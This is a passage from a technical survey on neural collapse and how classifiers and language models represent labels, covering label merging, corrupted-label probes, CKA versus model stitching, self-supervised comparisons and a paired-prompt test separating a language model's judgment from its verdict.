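and the average cosine is −1/(C − 1) whatever the arrangement. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points this out and withdraws an earlier claim that had relied on the average. Take four class means at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two of the six cosines are −1 and four are 0, so they average −1/3, exactly as in a tetrahedron, although these points form a flat square. What distinguishes the two is the spread of the cosines, which is zero only in the tetrahedron. Papyan and colleagues did measure the spread, and it shrank during training, so their result survives this objection.

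### Why the loss favors this arrangement

The training loss falls when the right label's logit rises above the others. A network could do this just by growing its weights, but training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so the network has to separate the labels with vectors of limited length. If every label has the same number of examples, the loss weights all labels equally, and the solution that minimizes the loss plus the penalty spreads the vectors evenly.

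The proofs of neural collapse mostly use a simplified model, called the unconstrained features model. It treats the last-layer activations of each training image as free numbers that training can set directly. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, use squared error as the loss and minimize

(1/2N) Σ‖Whᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ‖hᵢ‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

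Here N is the number of images, hᵢ is the activation vector of image i, and yᵢ is the code for its label, typically a list with a one in the label's place and zeros elsewhere. W and b are the readout weights and biases, and the λs set the strength of each penalty.

They argue for variability collapse by replacing the activations of all the dogs with the dogs' average. The error can't rise, because all dogs have the same target and squared error is convex. The penalty on the activations falls unless they were already identical, so they must be identical at the optimum. For example, if two dogs have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the readout weights ignore the second coordinate, moving both to (2, 0) leaves every score unchanged and reduces the sum of their squared lengths from 10 to 8. In this model, any feature that doesn't help with the label increases the penalty without reducing the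 error.

But the formula doesn't include the images, so a terrier and a truck that are both labeled "dog" collapse onto one point as easily as two terriers do. A real network has to compute each activation from the pixels, using the same weights for every image, so it may be much harder to send a terrier and a truck to exactly the same point. The model describes only what the labels would produce on their own, and experiments are needed to test whether the activations also retain information about the input.

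### Merging and splitting the labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, separated the two influences by giving networks labels that disagreed with the structure of the images. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, mostly without regard to meaning, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label and cats and ships another. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it fitted the training set perfectly.

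By the standard measures, the network collapsed as the theory predicts. The activations formed five clusters, and the five class means approached a simplex. But the average squared distance between the activations for two airplanes was smaller than that between the activations for an airplane and a dog, even though the network was trained to give airplanes and dogs the same label. When Yang and colleagues plotted the activations for one merged label at a time, they found two separate clusters, one for each original class.

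To measure how much had survived, they reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together, and then used a clustering algorithm to split each merged label into two clusters. This gave ten reconstructed classes without using any of the original labels. They trained a linear probe on the full activations to predict these classes and scored it on the original CIFAR-10 test set, after choosing the best match between clusters and class names. The probe was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the layer had contained only the merged label, no probe could have done better than about 50%, because each merged label covers two equally common classes.

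A linear probe can do this well on a nearly collapsed layer because its accuracy doesn't depend on scale. Suppose airplanes and dogs differ along some direction, and training shrinks all variation along that direction a hundredfold. The variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and almost disappears from any measure of collapse, but a probe with weights a hundred times larger separates the two classes exactly as before. So the merged label dominates the layer's activity, as neural collapse predicts, while "airplane" and "dog" remain as readable as they would be if they were labels.

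The extra structure remained after 1,000 epochs. How much of it survives depends on how different the images that share a label are. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, officially grouped into 20 families of similar things. When Yang and colleagues trained on the families, bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together but apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were mixed too. When they trained on 20 random groups instead, the original classes stayed much better separated. A network trained on a natural label such as "dog" may therefore retain less about breeds than one would expect from the 93%.

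In the reverse experiment, they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. Nothing visible distinguishes the two halves of a class, so the network can fit the twenty labels only by memorizing individual images. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters, one for each original class. The twenty labels had a clear effect only later, and the pairing of the two halves of each class was still visible at the end, though fainter. With merged labels, too, structure from the input appeared before structure from the labels.

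Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data come from four well-separated clusters, two for each label. After a certain number of training steps, two examples from one cluster have much more similar activations than two from different clusters with the same label. The theorem requires an input dimension far larger than the cube of the number of examples. It also describes only one stage of training, so it doesn't rule out a complete collapse later. In the experiments, the structure within labels appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and the amount of it depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

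A later experiment found that much longer training can weaken similar structure. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs, each combining an identification number, a shade of color and a variant of a shape. The eight labels were combinations such as "red circle". Around epoch 30, a red circle's activations resembled a red square's more than a blue star's, although nothing in the labels indicated that the two red shapes were related. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened and the activations had moved towards the simplex, especially in the larger models.

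Zhao and colleagues suggest that the structure in image classifiers is also temporary. But their main result concerns similarities between labels, while Yang and colleagues used their clustering test to look for differences within one label. Zhao and colleagues' main measure is also a correlation over all pairs of inputs, which would barely register differences as small as those the clustering test detected, so both results can be right. Zhao and colleagues also checked other layers and found that the label-driven pattern was generally strongest near the readout, while similarities of color and shape could remain visible in earlier layers.

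### What survives in the logits

The logits come one step after the last hidden layer, and a perfect classifier would need nothing there except the label. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how much more the logits contain by reconstructing photographs from them. They froze an ImageNet classifier and trained an image generator that received only the 1,000 logits and random noise. A second network learned to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones and to check whether a picture matched the logits, while the generator learned to fool it.

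The pictures rebuilt from unseen photographs generally kept the color, texture and background of the originals, but lost the number of objects, their exact positions, and whether the picture faced left or right. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned to ignore position and left-right orientation because their training included shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Pictures rebuilt from the logits of misclassified photographs were equally faithful, which suggests that the network had encoded the contents correctly but drawn the boundary between labels in the wrong place.

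Some of this detail may be a by-product of having 1,000 labels, since a dog lying next to a ball can raise the scores of several ball classes. But that can't explain why, in a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool it), adding the same constant to every logit mainly affected the contrast and sharpness of the rebuilt picture. The constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss doesn't train the network to encode anything in it. When Teterwak and colleagues brightened the original photographs, the logits also shifted.

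The same classifier retained more detail than an ordinary one. Four people compared 64 pairs of rebuilt pictures with the originals and chose the one from the robust classifier as closer 76.5% of the time. But the generator rebuilds pictures imperfectly. When Teterwak and colleagues ran the robust classifier on the rebuilt pictures, it correctly labeled only 54% of those whose originals it had classified correctly. The logits may therefore contain details that are missing from the rebuilt picture, and the generator may have added details that are typical of the class. Only details that vary within a class and match the original are good evidence of what the logits retain.

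### Language models

Neural collapse depends on conditions that language models don't meet. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four: the number of labels must be no more than the layer's number of dimensions plus one, the labels must be equally frequent, similar inputs must have the same label, and training must continue past zero error. Their small models, trained on children's stories, had 29,233 tokens as labels but only 64 to 1,024 dimensions, too few to form a simplex. Over half of the stories begin "Once upon a time", but a comma follows the phrase in only about three-quarters of those. A model's activations at that point are identical in every such story, so training cannot separate the stories with a comma from those without.

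Larger and longer-trained models still moved partway toward neural collapse. Their class means were spread more evenly over a sphere, and their predictions more often matched the class with the nearest mean. The readout weights did not align with the class means, so the models did not show self-duality.

Wu and Papyan also report that the variation within each label fell sharply with scale, but their measure makes this hard to interpret. They divide the within-label variance by the fourth power of the distance between two class means. If a model doubled all its activations, the variance would rise fourfold and the fourth power of the distance sixteenfold, so the measure would fall to a quarter with no change in shape. Wu and Papyan also found that class means get longer in wider and longer-trained models. Abrahao describes how the same measure produced a false trend with model size in an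 earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

Shares of variance avoid this problem because they have no units. Abrahao computed them for 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, grouping late-layer activations by the token that came next in the text. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts followed by the same token, and only 9–21% was between tokens. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the same-token share was 69%, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, although the largest models had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

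The label in this calculation is the token that actually came next, which often differs from the model's prediction. Some of the spread within a token's group therefore comes from ambiguous contexts, such as "Once upon a time", that belong to several groups. Grouping the contexts by the model's top prediction would remove this spread and probably raise the label's share.

Even so, the activations can't collapse completely. Suppose "is" and "was" belong to one category, and the context determines which of them is right. The readout can produce the right token only if the activations differ between the two kinds of context. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread of activations within the category must be at least proportional to the information that the context gives about which token comes next. In all 16 combinations of trained model and grouping that Abrahao tested,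 the spread between the means of different tokens in a category followed this information. Total variance did not, so the theorem doesn't explain why variation within a single token takes up so much of the layer.

The label's share doesn't rise steadily during training either. Abrahao sorted the tokens into ten broad categories and tracked the Pythia models from the start of training. The share of variance due to differences between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

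So a language model's "yes" is unlikely to form the tight cluster that a classifier's "dog" does, and the absence of a cluster isn't evidence that the verdict is an ordinary feature. The measurements are worth repeating on a language model fine-tuned to choose between a few balanced labels, because that is closer to the original setting.

### Angles that depend on convention

Some of the geometry depends on the training setup. Massion and colleagues studied the simplified model with squared error, standard one-hot codes (a single 1 among zeros) and equally frequent labels. With little or no penalty on the biases, the class means form a simplex even before centering. As the penalty increases, they become closer to perpendicular. For two labels, the cosine between uncentered class means changes from −1 towards 0, although the task is the same.

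One-hot codes are not centered on zero. With two labels, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (½, ½). An unpenalized bias absorbs this average and leaves (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which are exact opposites. A strong penalty on the bias keeps it close to zero, so the activations have to produce the average instead. Subtracting the common center gives the same simplex in both cases, so angles should be compared only after centering.

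Self-duality also depends on the label codes. Rotating all the codes leaves the best class means unchanged but rotates the readout weights, so the two no longer line up. Variability collapse holds for any code. Massion and colleagues proved these results only for the simplified model, but the results show that a failure of self-duality alone is weak evidence about how a network represents its labels.

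Angles between readout weights are even less informative. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting (½, ½) instead gives a cosine of −1. All three networks assign the same probabilities to every input. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell Us* that, for softmax classifiers in general, the cosine between two labels' readout weights gives no information about the probabilities.

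In a softmax classifier, the cosines between the labels' weight vectors don't determine which rankings of the labels are possible. Nielsen and Grivas show two classifiers with identical cosines, one of which can never rank the third label first. The possible rankings are determined by cosines between differences of weight vectors, such as w₁ − w₂ and w₁ − w₃. In networks with a separate yes/no output for each label, ordinary cosines between the weight vectors do determine which combinations of labels can occur together. So saying that the readout weights for cat and dog are similar can be meaningful for a network with yes/no outputs but uninformative for a softmax classifier.

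### Running the measurement

The measurements use the last hidden layer's activations for the training images and for a held-out set, saved at several points during training. For each set, one computes the class means, subtracts their common center, and calculates NC1, along with the label's share of total variance and the spread of the means' lengths and of the cosines between them. Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for the variance share. With n images per label, even a meaningless grouping accounts for about 1/n of the variance, or 10% for ten images each, because averages of small groups differ by chance.

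Both training and test images are necessary because collapse on one set doesn't guarantee collapse on the other. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a ResNet-18 had collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. In several settings, networks that collapsed more in training performed worse on test data and on new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found that test accuracy usually improved during the late phase of training, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, though it fell in three of their 21 combinations of network and dataset.

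Part of the failure on test images may come from misclassified images. A cat-or-dog classifier might send every image to exactly +1 or −1, with 10% of each category going to the wrong point. When the images are grouped by predicted category, they have collapsed perfectly and NC1 is zero. When they are grouped by true category, the class means are at ±0.8, the variance within each category is 0.36 and the variance between them is 0.64, so NC1 is ½ × 0.36/0.64, or 0.28. Calculating NC1 both ways shows how much of the remaining spread comes from errors.

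The share of variance for "dog" should also be compared with the shares for well-matched features, computed on the same images. But these shares depend on the layer's coordinates. In the two-activation example above, dividing values on the second axis by ten would raise the label's share from 20% to 93%, yet the network's answers would stay the same because its readout weights ignore that axis. A large share therefore reflects the scale that training gave the label and doesn't establish that the other features have disappeared.

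The mistaken conclusion that only the label is left usually comes from seeing a tiny NC1 and a plot with five tight clusters. The merged-label network of Yang and colleagues would have passed both tests, even though it retained more than the label. To check for other information, a researcher can examine one label at a time, for instance by training a probe on only dog images to distinguish dogs on grass from dogs on carpet.

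This probe can miss a feature that has shrunk a hundredfold, because reading it takes weights a hundred times larger and many standard probes penalize large weights. Rescaling the activations within the label so that every direction has the same variance fixes this. A researcher who doesn't know which properties to look for can cluster the activations within each label, as Yang and colleagues did, and then check what the images in each cluster have in common.

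## Comparing networks trained with different labels or none

The clusters within a label show what else a network retains, but not how it would have encoded "dog" if nobody had trained it to output "dog". To find that out, researchers can train a second network on the same pictures with different labels, random labels or no labels, and look for "dog" there. If the second network encodes "dog" in the same way, training on the label didn't change how the first network encodes it.

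If the two networks differ, the cause may be the label or anything else that differed between the training runs, including the random starting weights. The comparison therefore needs another network trained in exactly the same way from different starting weights, to show how much two runs differ when the label is the same. It also needs an untrained network, to show how much of the similarity comes from the architecture and the pictures alone.

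### Similarity measures and stitching

Two networks can learn the same features and put them on different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which images each layer treats as similar. For one layer, a researcher subtracts the average activations and takes the dot product of every pair of images, which gives a large table of numbers. CKA is the cosine between the tables of two layers, with each table read as one long vector. An equivalent formula is

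CKA(φ, σ) = ‖Cov(φ, σ)‖² / (‖Cov(φ)‖ · ‖Cov(σ)‖),

where φ and σ are the activations of the two layers and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if one rotates a layer's activations or multiplies them all by a constant.

Features with high variance dominate CKA. Suppose a layer encodes "dog" with variance 10 and "grass" with variance 1, and the two are independent. Its CKA with a layer that encodes only "dog" is 10/√(10² + 1²), or 0.995. Its CKA with a layer that encodes only "grass" is 1/√101, or 0.10, although "grass" is just as readable in the first layer. A high CKA between two networks therefore mainly shows that their highest-variance features agree.

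Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, recommend a different test. They freeze two trained networks, A and B, and place the lower layers of B beneath the upper layers of A, with one small trainable layer s between them. The stitching penalty at layer ℓ is

penalty = min over s of L(A above ℓ ∘ s ∘ B up to ℓ) − L(A),

where L is the error and ∘ means that one part feeds into the next. They fit s on the training images and measure the error on test images. In a convolutional network, s is linear and treats every position in the image alike, so it can recombine channels but do little else. To check that s wasn't learning the task by itself, they also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

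Bansal and colleagues give several reasons for preferring stitching to CKA. A penalty of 3 percentage points is easy to interpret, but the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is not. Useless activations also lower CKA. For example, adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a layer of 100 independent activations, all with the same variance, gives a CKA of only 0.30 between the old layer and the new one. A stitching layer can discard the noise. Stitching can also show that one network's layers are better than another's. When Bansal and colleagues put the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images beneath the upper layers of one trained on 10,000, the error fell.

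For labels, though, the insensitivity of stitching is also a weakness. If "dog" has a hundred times more variance in one network than in the other, the stitching layer s can rescale it and keep the penalty near zero. Near the end of the network, s and the readout together are almost equivalent to a linear probe trained on the labels, so a low penalty there shows little more than that the labels are linearly readable. CKA is better for detecting that a label dominates a layer's variance, while stitching is better for detecting whether a layer contains the information another network needs to compute the label.

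### Training without labels

SimCLR is a method for training an image network without category labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, by cropping it and changing its colors for instance, and trains the network to match the copies that came from the same photograph. For copies i and j of one photograph, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(vᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(vᵢ, vₖ)/τ)],

where v is the network's output for a copy, sim is the cosine, τ is a constant, and k runs over all the other copies in the batch. This is a softmax in which the right answer is the other copy of the same photograph, so "dog" never enters the calculation. Methods of this kind are called contrastive.

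Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained three ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and three with labels, all on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to a running total. The running totals of the two kinds of network were similar at corresponding depths, as measured by CKA, until they diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks. The outputs of individual blocks were similar only in the earliest layers, so the networks reached similar intermediate representations by different steps.

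Grigg and colleagues then measured the CKA between each layer and the one-hot codes of the labels. This CKA reaches 1 only if all images with the same label share one point and those points form a simplex, which is complete neural collapse. It rose with depth in both kinds of network, but much faster in the supervised networks in the last group of blocks. Linear probes for the ten classes also improved with depth in both. So a class such as "dog" becomes easier to decode in deeper layers even when a network is trained without labels, and training on labels mainly changes the geometry of the final layers.

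Learning to ignore crops and color changes taught a network much about the classes, but supervised training didn't teach it to ignore those alterations. Grigg and colleagues tested this by making two altered copies of the whole test set and comparing the networks' activations for each. In the SimCLR networks, the activations for the two copies became more alike with depth. In the supervised networks, they became less alike until the last group of blocks, where they became slightly more alike again.

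Training without labels still uses human knowledge of the categories. People chose alterations, such as cropping and recoloring, that don't change whether an image shows a dog, which gave the network a strong hint about what to ignore. Labels also weren't the only difference between the two kinds of training. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 epochs on strongly altered images, and the supervised networks trained for 300 epochs on less strongly altered ones.

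Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, used the same set of alterations for both kinds of training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on part of CIFAR-100 and tested them on categories that were not in either network's training data. For each new category, they averaged the activations of ten images, then assigned each remaining image to the category with the nearest average. They report that the contrastive network's confusions closely resemble both the way people group objects and the mistakes people make. That network was not trained to output categories, so its category structure must come from the images and the alterations.

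Stitching makes the networks look even more similar. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with three label-free methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) and placed their lower layers beneath the upper layers of a supervised network. The error rose by at most about 5 percentage points, wherever they joined the networks. In a smaller experiment with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the increase never exceeded 3 points, although the CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

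Low CKA is compatible with a small stitching penalty. If supervised training stretches the label directions, CKA falls, but a linear stitching layer can undo the stretch. The low CKA values are weak evidence of such stretching, because Bansal and colleagues found that CKA can also be very low between networks that differ only in their random starting weights, even when the stitching penalty is close to zero.

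An older study, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), points the other way. It counted the neurons whose activity matched the location of an object, texture or other concept in annotated images. Compared with networks trained on category labels, networks trained without them had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The label-free methods of the time, such as learning to color gray photographs, were weaker than SimCLR, which may explain part of the gap. Network Dissection also counts only single neurons. A network that encodes "dog" along a direction involving hundreds of neurons may have no dog detector to count, but this would not affect CKA or stitching. Training on labels could therefore make a single-neuron dog detector more likely, even if a network can learn a direction for "dog" without them.

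### Coarser labels

Contrastive networks and classifiers are trained by different methods, so a closer comparison keeps the method the same and changes only the labels. Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with just two labels, animal and object, and then connected its lower layers to the upper layers of an ordinary ten-class network. The two-label network's layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own layers up to about halfway through the network.

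The two-label network had no "dog" label, and its training did not reward it for distinguishing dogs from cats, but the first half of its layers still supplied the information the other network needed to do so. The later layers depended more on the labels. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results from merging CIFAR-10 labels, where distinctions between classes were lost more in natural groups than in random ones.

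Mislabeled pictures made little difference to the lower layers either. When Bansal and colleagues replaced 10% or 50% of the labels with random ones, the first half of the network was still as good as the first half of a normally trained one. It was worse only when all the labels were random.

### Labels that carry no information

Training on random labels isolates what the output alone contributes, because a random label, unlike an ordinary one, is not also a property of the picture. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can reach perfect training accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, as Ketha and Ramaswamy recount in a study described below. "Label 7" then stands only for a list of training pictures. By the softmax argument, it must still be linearly readable in the last hidden layer for those pictures, but a new picture has no correct label to read.

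Networks trained on random labels still learn something about images, even though these labels, unlike a feature such as fur, have no connection to what the images show. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that the principal components (directions of greatest variation) of the network's weights align with those of the data. Networks that had first learned random labels then trained faster on new images, with either real or random labels, than networks starting from scratch. The size of the weights could explain part of such an advantage, but the advantage remained after Maennel and colleagues accounted for weight size. They also found that specialization in the later layers can hide the benefit.

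This is compatible with the poor stitching result for fully random labels. Weights aligned with the main variation in the pictures are a good starting point for further training, but they don't necessarily provide the features that another network's upper layers use to recognize a dog. A network trained on entirely random labels learns general statistics of images, but if even half the labels are correct, it learns useful intermediate features.

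### Networks that memorize wrong labels

When some training labels are random, thousands of pictures can have a label that differs from their true category. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used such labels to test whether a network that has memorized wrong labels still encodes the right ones. They gave a share of the training pictures labels drawn at random, which are occasionally correct. With ten classes and a share of 80%, about 72% of all the training labels end up wrong. They trained most of the networks to fit almost every label, right or wrong.

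Alain and Bengio had avoided probing such networks because they expected meaningless results. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe without fitting it to the labels. For each label, the probe finds the subspace through the origin that contains 99% of the variance in the activations of the training pictures with that label. It then gives a new picture the label whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the picture's activations.

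The probe used the same corrupted labels as the network, yet it was usually much more accurate on correctly labeled test pictures. With 80% corruption, a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits got 34% right, while the probe on its later layers got over 80%. For a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. In every combination of network, dataset and corruption level from 20% to 80%, except a ResNet-18 with 20% corruption, the probe was more accurate than the network on at least one layer.

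A probe can recover true categories from mostly wrong labels because the errors cancel out. Suppose a layer still groups pictures by their true digit, with mean activations μₖ for digit k. At 80% corruption, 28% of the pictures labeled "3" are really threes and 8% belong to each of the other nine digits. Their average is

0.2 μ₃ + 0.8 μ̄,

where μ̄ is the mean over all digits. The second term is the same for every label, so the difference between two labels' averages still points from one true digit to the other. A simple probe based on label averages did about as well as the subspace probe in Ketha and Ramaswamy's tests. At 100% corruption the first term disappears, and the labels no longer contain any information that could point to the true digits.

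The probe even identified the true digit in pictures that the network had learned to mislabel. With 40% corruption, about 64% of the training labels are correct, so a probe that only reproduced them would match the true digit about that often. In a middle layer of the MNIST network, the probe matched the true digit over 90% of the time.

### What the readout leaves unused

This probe is nonlinear, so it may compute something the network can't. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, therefore built a linear version that uses a single direction for each label, the main direction of the activations with that label. They replaced the network's readout weights with these directions and set the biases to zero, without changing the hidden layers or training the network further.

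Test accuracy rose immediately in most of the networks. In several that Ketha and Ramaswamy examined further, accuracy on the corrupted training set dropped to roughly the share of labels that were correct, so the edited networks had largely stopped giving the memorized wrong answers. By the softmax argument, the memorized labels must have been linearly readable in the last hidden layer before the edit, and the edit shows that the true categories were too. The readout weights determined which of the two the network gave as its output.

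ResNet-18 was again the exception. Answers read from its later layers were no better than the network's own, and when few labels were corrupted, the edit made the network perform worse. In another experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks after 40 epochs and then continued training them on the corrupted labels. Test accuracy often fell again, but it usually ended higher than without the edit.

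Early in training, the networks' accuracy and the probes' accuracy mostly rose together. Later, the networks' accuracy on true labels fell sharply, while the probes' accuracy on the best layers fell less. Yang and colleagues saw a similar order with split labels. The activations grouped first by original class and only later by the arbitrary labels.

An untrained network already passes on a lot of information about its input, so a probe's success doesn't by itself show that the networks learned the true categories as ordinary features while outputting something else. When Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the subspace probe to networks with random weights, it was more accurate than on the trained networks in four cases at 60% and 80% corruption. One of these was the MNIST network at 80% corruption, which had produced the gap between 34% and 80%. With the linear probe there was only one such case,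 AlexNet on a reduced version of ImageNet. Training on mostly wrong labels therefore usually made the true categories easier to read linearly, but some of the information was present before training.

Pictures with uncorrupted labels were also still labeled with their true category. Only 100% corruption removes the connection between label and category. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a network on fully corrupted labels, then gave the probe the true ones. The probe got 95% of the MNIST test digits right, though the network itself was at chance. Alain and Bengio's linear probe had an error of only 8% on raw MNIST pixels, so this result shows that memorizing random labels didn't destroy the information about digits, but not that the network had learned to recognize them. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the probe got 4% right.

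### Being relevant and being easy

Changing how a network is trained can change not only what it must output, but also which features are easy to learn, how often they occur and which one the network learns first. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial datasets to control which input features were relevant to the task. Training enhanced the relevant features and partially suppressed the irrelevant ones. Relevance therefore has its own effect, but it isn't unique to labels, since fur is also relevant to a network that has to output "dog".

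Sometimes an easy feature that weakly predicted the label suppressed a harder feature that predicted it better. Networks trained to recognize both an easy and a hard feature had representations most like those of networks that used only the easy one.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that their networks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled one trained on a different task. This seems to conflict with the similarity that Grigg and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues found across training regimes. The results probably differ because matching two crops of a dog photo and naming the dog depend on many of the same features, whereas an experimenter can design artificial tasks that share almost none. If a researcher compares a dog classifier with a network trained on something unrelated, "dog" may look special only because training suppressed it in the other network.

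Lampinen and colleagues made every property a label, so the properties did not differ in relevance. The easy property still had about ten times the hard one's share of the variance. Since both were labels, being a label can't explain the gap.

Lampinen and colleagues also tracked the shares of variance during training. The network learned the easy property almost immediately, but the variance devoted to it kept growing long afterwards, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard one. The variance devoted to a label can therefore increase without the network getting better at predicting it.

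The gap that remained when the network learned the hard property first came partly from how Lampinen and colleagues measured it. A network can compute a hard property in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. To determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These steps account for variance that a regression on the final answer doesn't detect.

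To include the intermediate features, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all sixteen combinations of the four inputs that determine the hard property. When the network had learned both properties together, the gap between the easy and hard properties was still large. When it had learned the hard one first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard property explained slightly more variance. The order of learning and the spread of a hard property over several intermediate features therefore together account for most of the difference. This spread may also affect the label "dog", if the network computes it from fur, snout and ears and a measurement counts only the variance that those features leave unexplained.

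The bias also depended on other details of training. Transformers that reported several properties in sequence tended to give more variance to the earlier ones. Deeper networks had larger gaps between easy and hard properties. Simple networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout slightly favored the hard property by the end of training, so the bias can go in either direction.

These differences in variance also distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares which inputs networks treat as similar. They found that networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. The high CKA that Grigg and colleagues found in intermediate layers might therefore partly reflect simple features that any training regime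 produces, and "dog" might contribute little to it. Their linear probes for the classes don't have this problem, so the probes are better evidence that "dog" develops without labels.

Probes can also be biased toward easy properties. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen activations to predict a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A "dog" probe trained on ordinary photographs may likewise rely on whichever correlated feature has the most variance.

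### Measuring the effect of being a label

To test whether a label has special status, it is therefore useful to measure how much a property's share of variance changes when the property becomes a label. A large share alone is not enough evidence.

Suppose "dog" has ten times the variance of "outdoors" in the last hidden layer of a cat-or-dog classifier, but only twice the variance of "outdoors" in a contrastive network trained on the same photographs. Training on the label then accounts for at most a factor of five, because the other factor of two appears without it. Training a third network to output "outdoors" instead tests whether the effect is general. If "outdoors" gains about as much when it becomes the label, the gain comes from being an output rather than from anything particular to dogs. Each network needs several training runs from different starting weights, because a factor of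 five is weak evidence if repeated runs differ by a factor of three.

Training a network on breeds instead of "dog" and "cat" can reduce the share of variance that "dog" accounts for simply because there are more labels, even though the network must still tell every dog from every cat. Suppose a network has K equally common labels, half of them dog breeds and half cat breeds, and its last layer has collapsed completely into a simplex. The variance is then the same in all K − 1 directions that separate the labels. The difference between dogs and cats is one of those directions, so its share is 1/(K − 1), which is 100% with two labels and about 5% with twenty. The breed network is still useful for testing when "dog" becomes readable, but its variance shares need to be compared with 1/(K − 1).

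Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with a few million to a few tens of millions of parameters, and Bansal and colleagues note that all of their results are in vision. The same comparison can't quite be made with a language model, because training on text has already taught it to output "yes" and "no" in many contexts before anyone trains it to give verdicts, so there is no version of the model that never had to output the label. The closest substitute is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on the verdict, and with a second copy fine-tuned on the same inputs to answer a different question.

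## Separating a language model's judgment from the verdict it gives

Language models allow a test that image classifiers don't. A cat-or-dog classifier can report a dog only through its "dog" unit, whereas a language model can report that an answer is right by saying "Yes", "True", "A" or "1", or by saying "No" if the question was whether the answer is wrong. Researchers can therefore vary the content and the label independently. If part of the model's activity for a given input stays the same whatever word the instruction calls for, it encodes the judgment, and if it changes with the required word, it relates to the verdict. Researchers also no longer have to rely on the network's errors to find inputs on which the two differ.

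### Asking for the same judgment in different words

Jang, Lee and colleagues built this test from paired prompts in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026). A model first answered a question from one of four standard sets covering arithmetic, science, trivia and academic subjects. It then received the question and its own answer, followed by an instruction such as "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." Other instructions asked for True or False, for A or B, or for a full sentence. One swapped the letters so that B meant correct, and another asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. The main experiments used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in fourteen combinations of model and question set.

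For each combination, Jang and colleagues recorded the final layer's activations just before the verdict and fitted a linear probe under the Yes/No instruction. They call this probe a readout, but it is separate from the network's own readout weights. They standardized the activations, then calculated the probe's direction, w, by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones, according to the question sets' answer keys. They chose this simple probe because tuned probes transferred less well between instructions.

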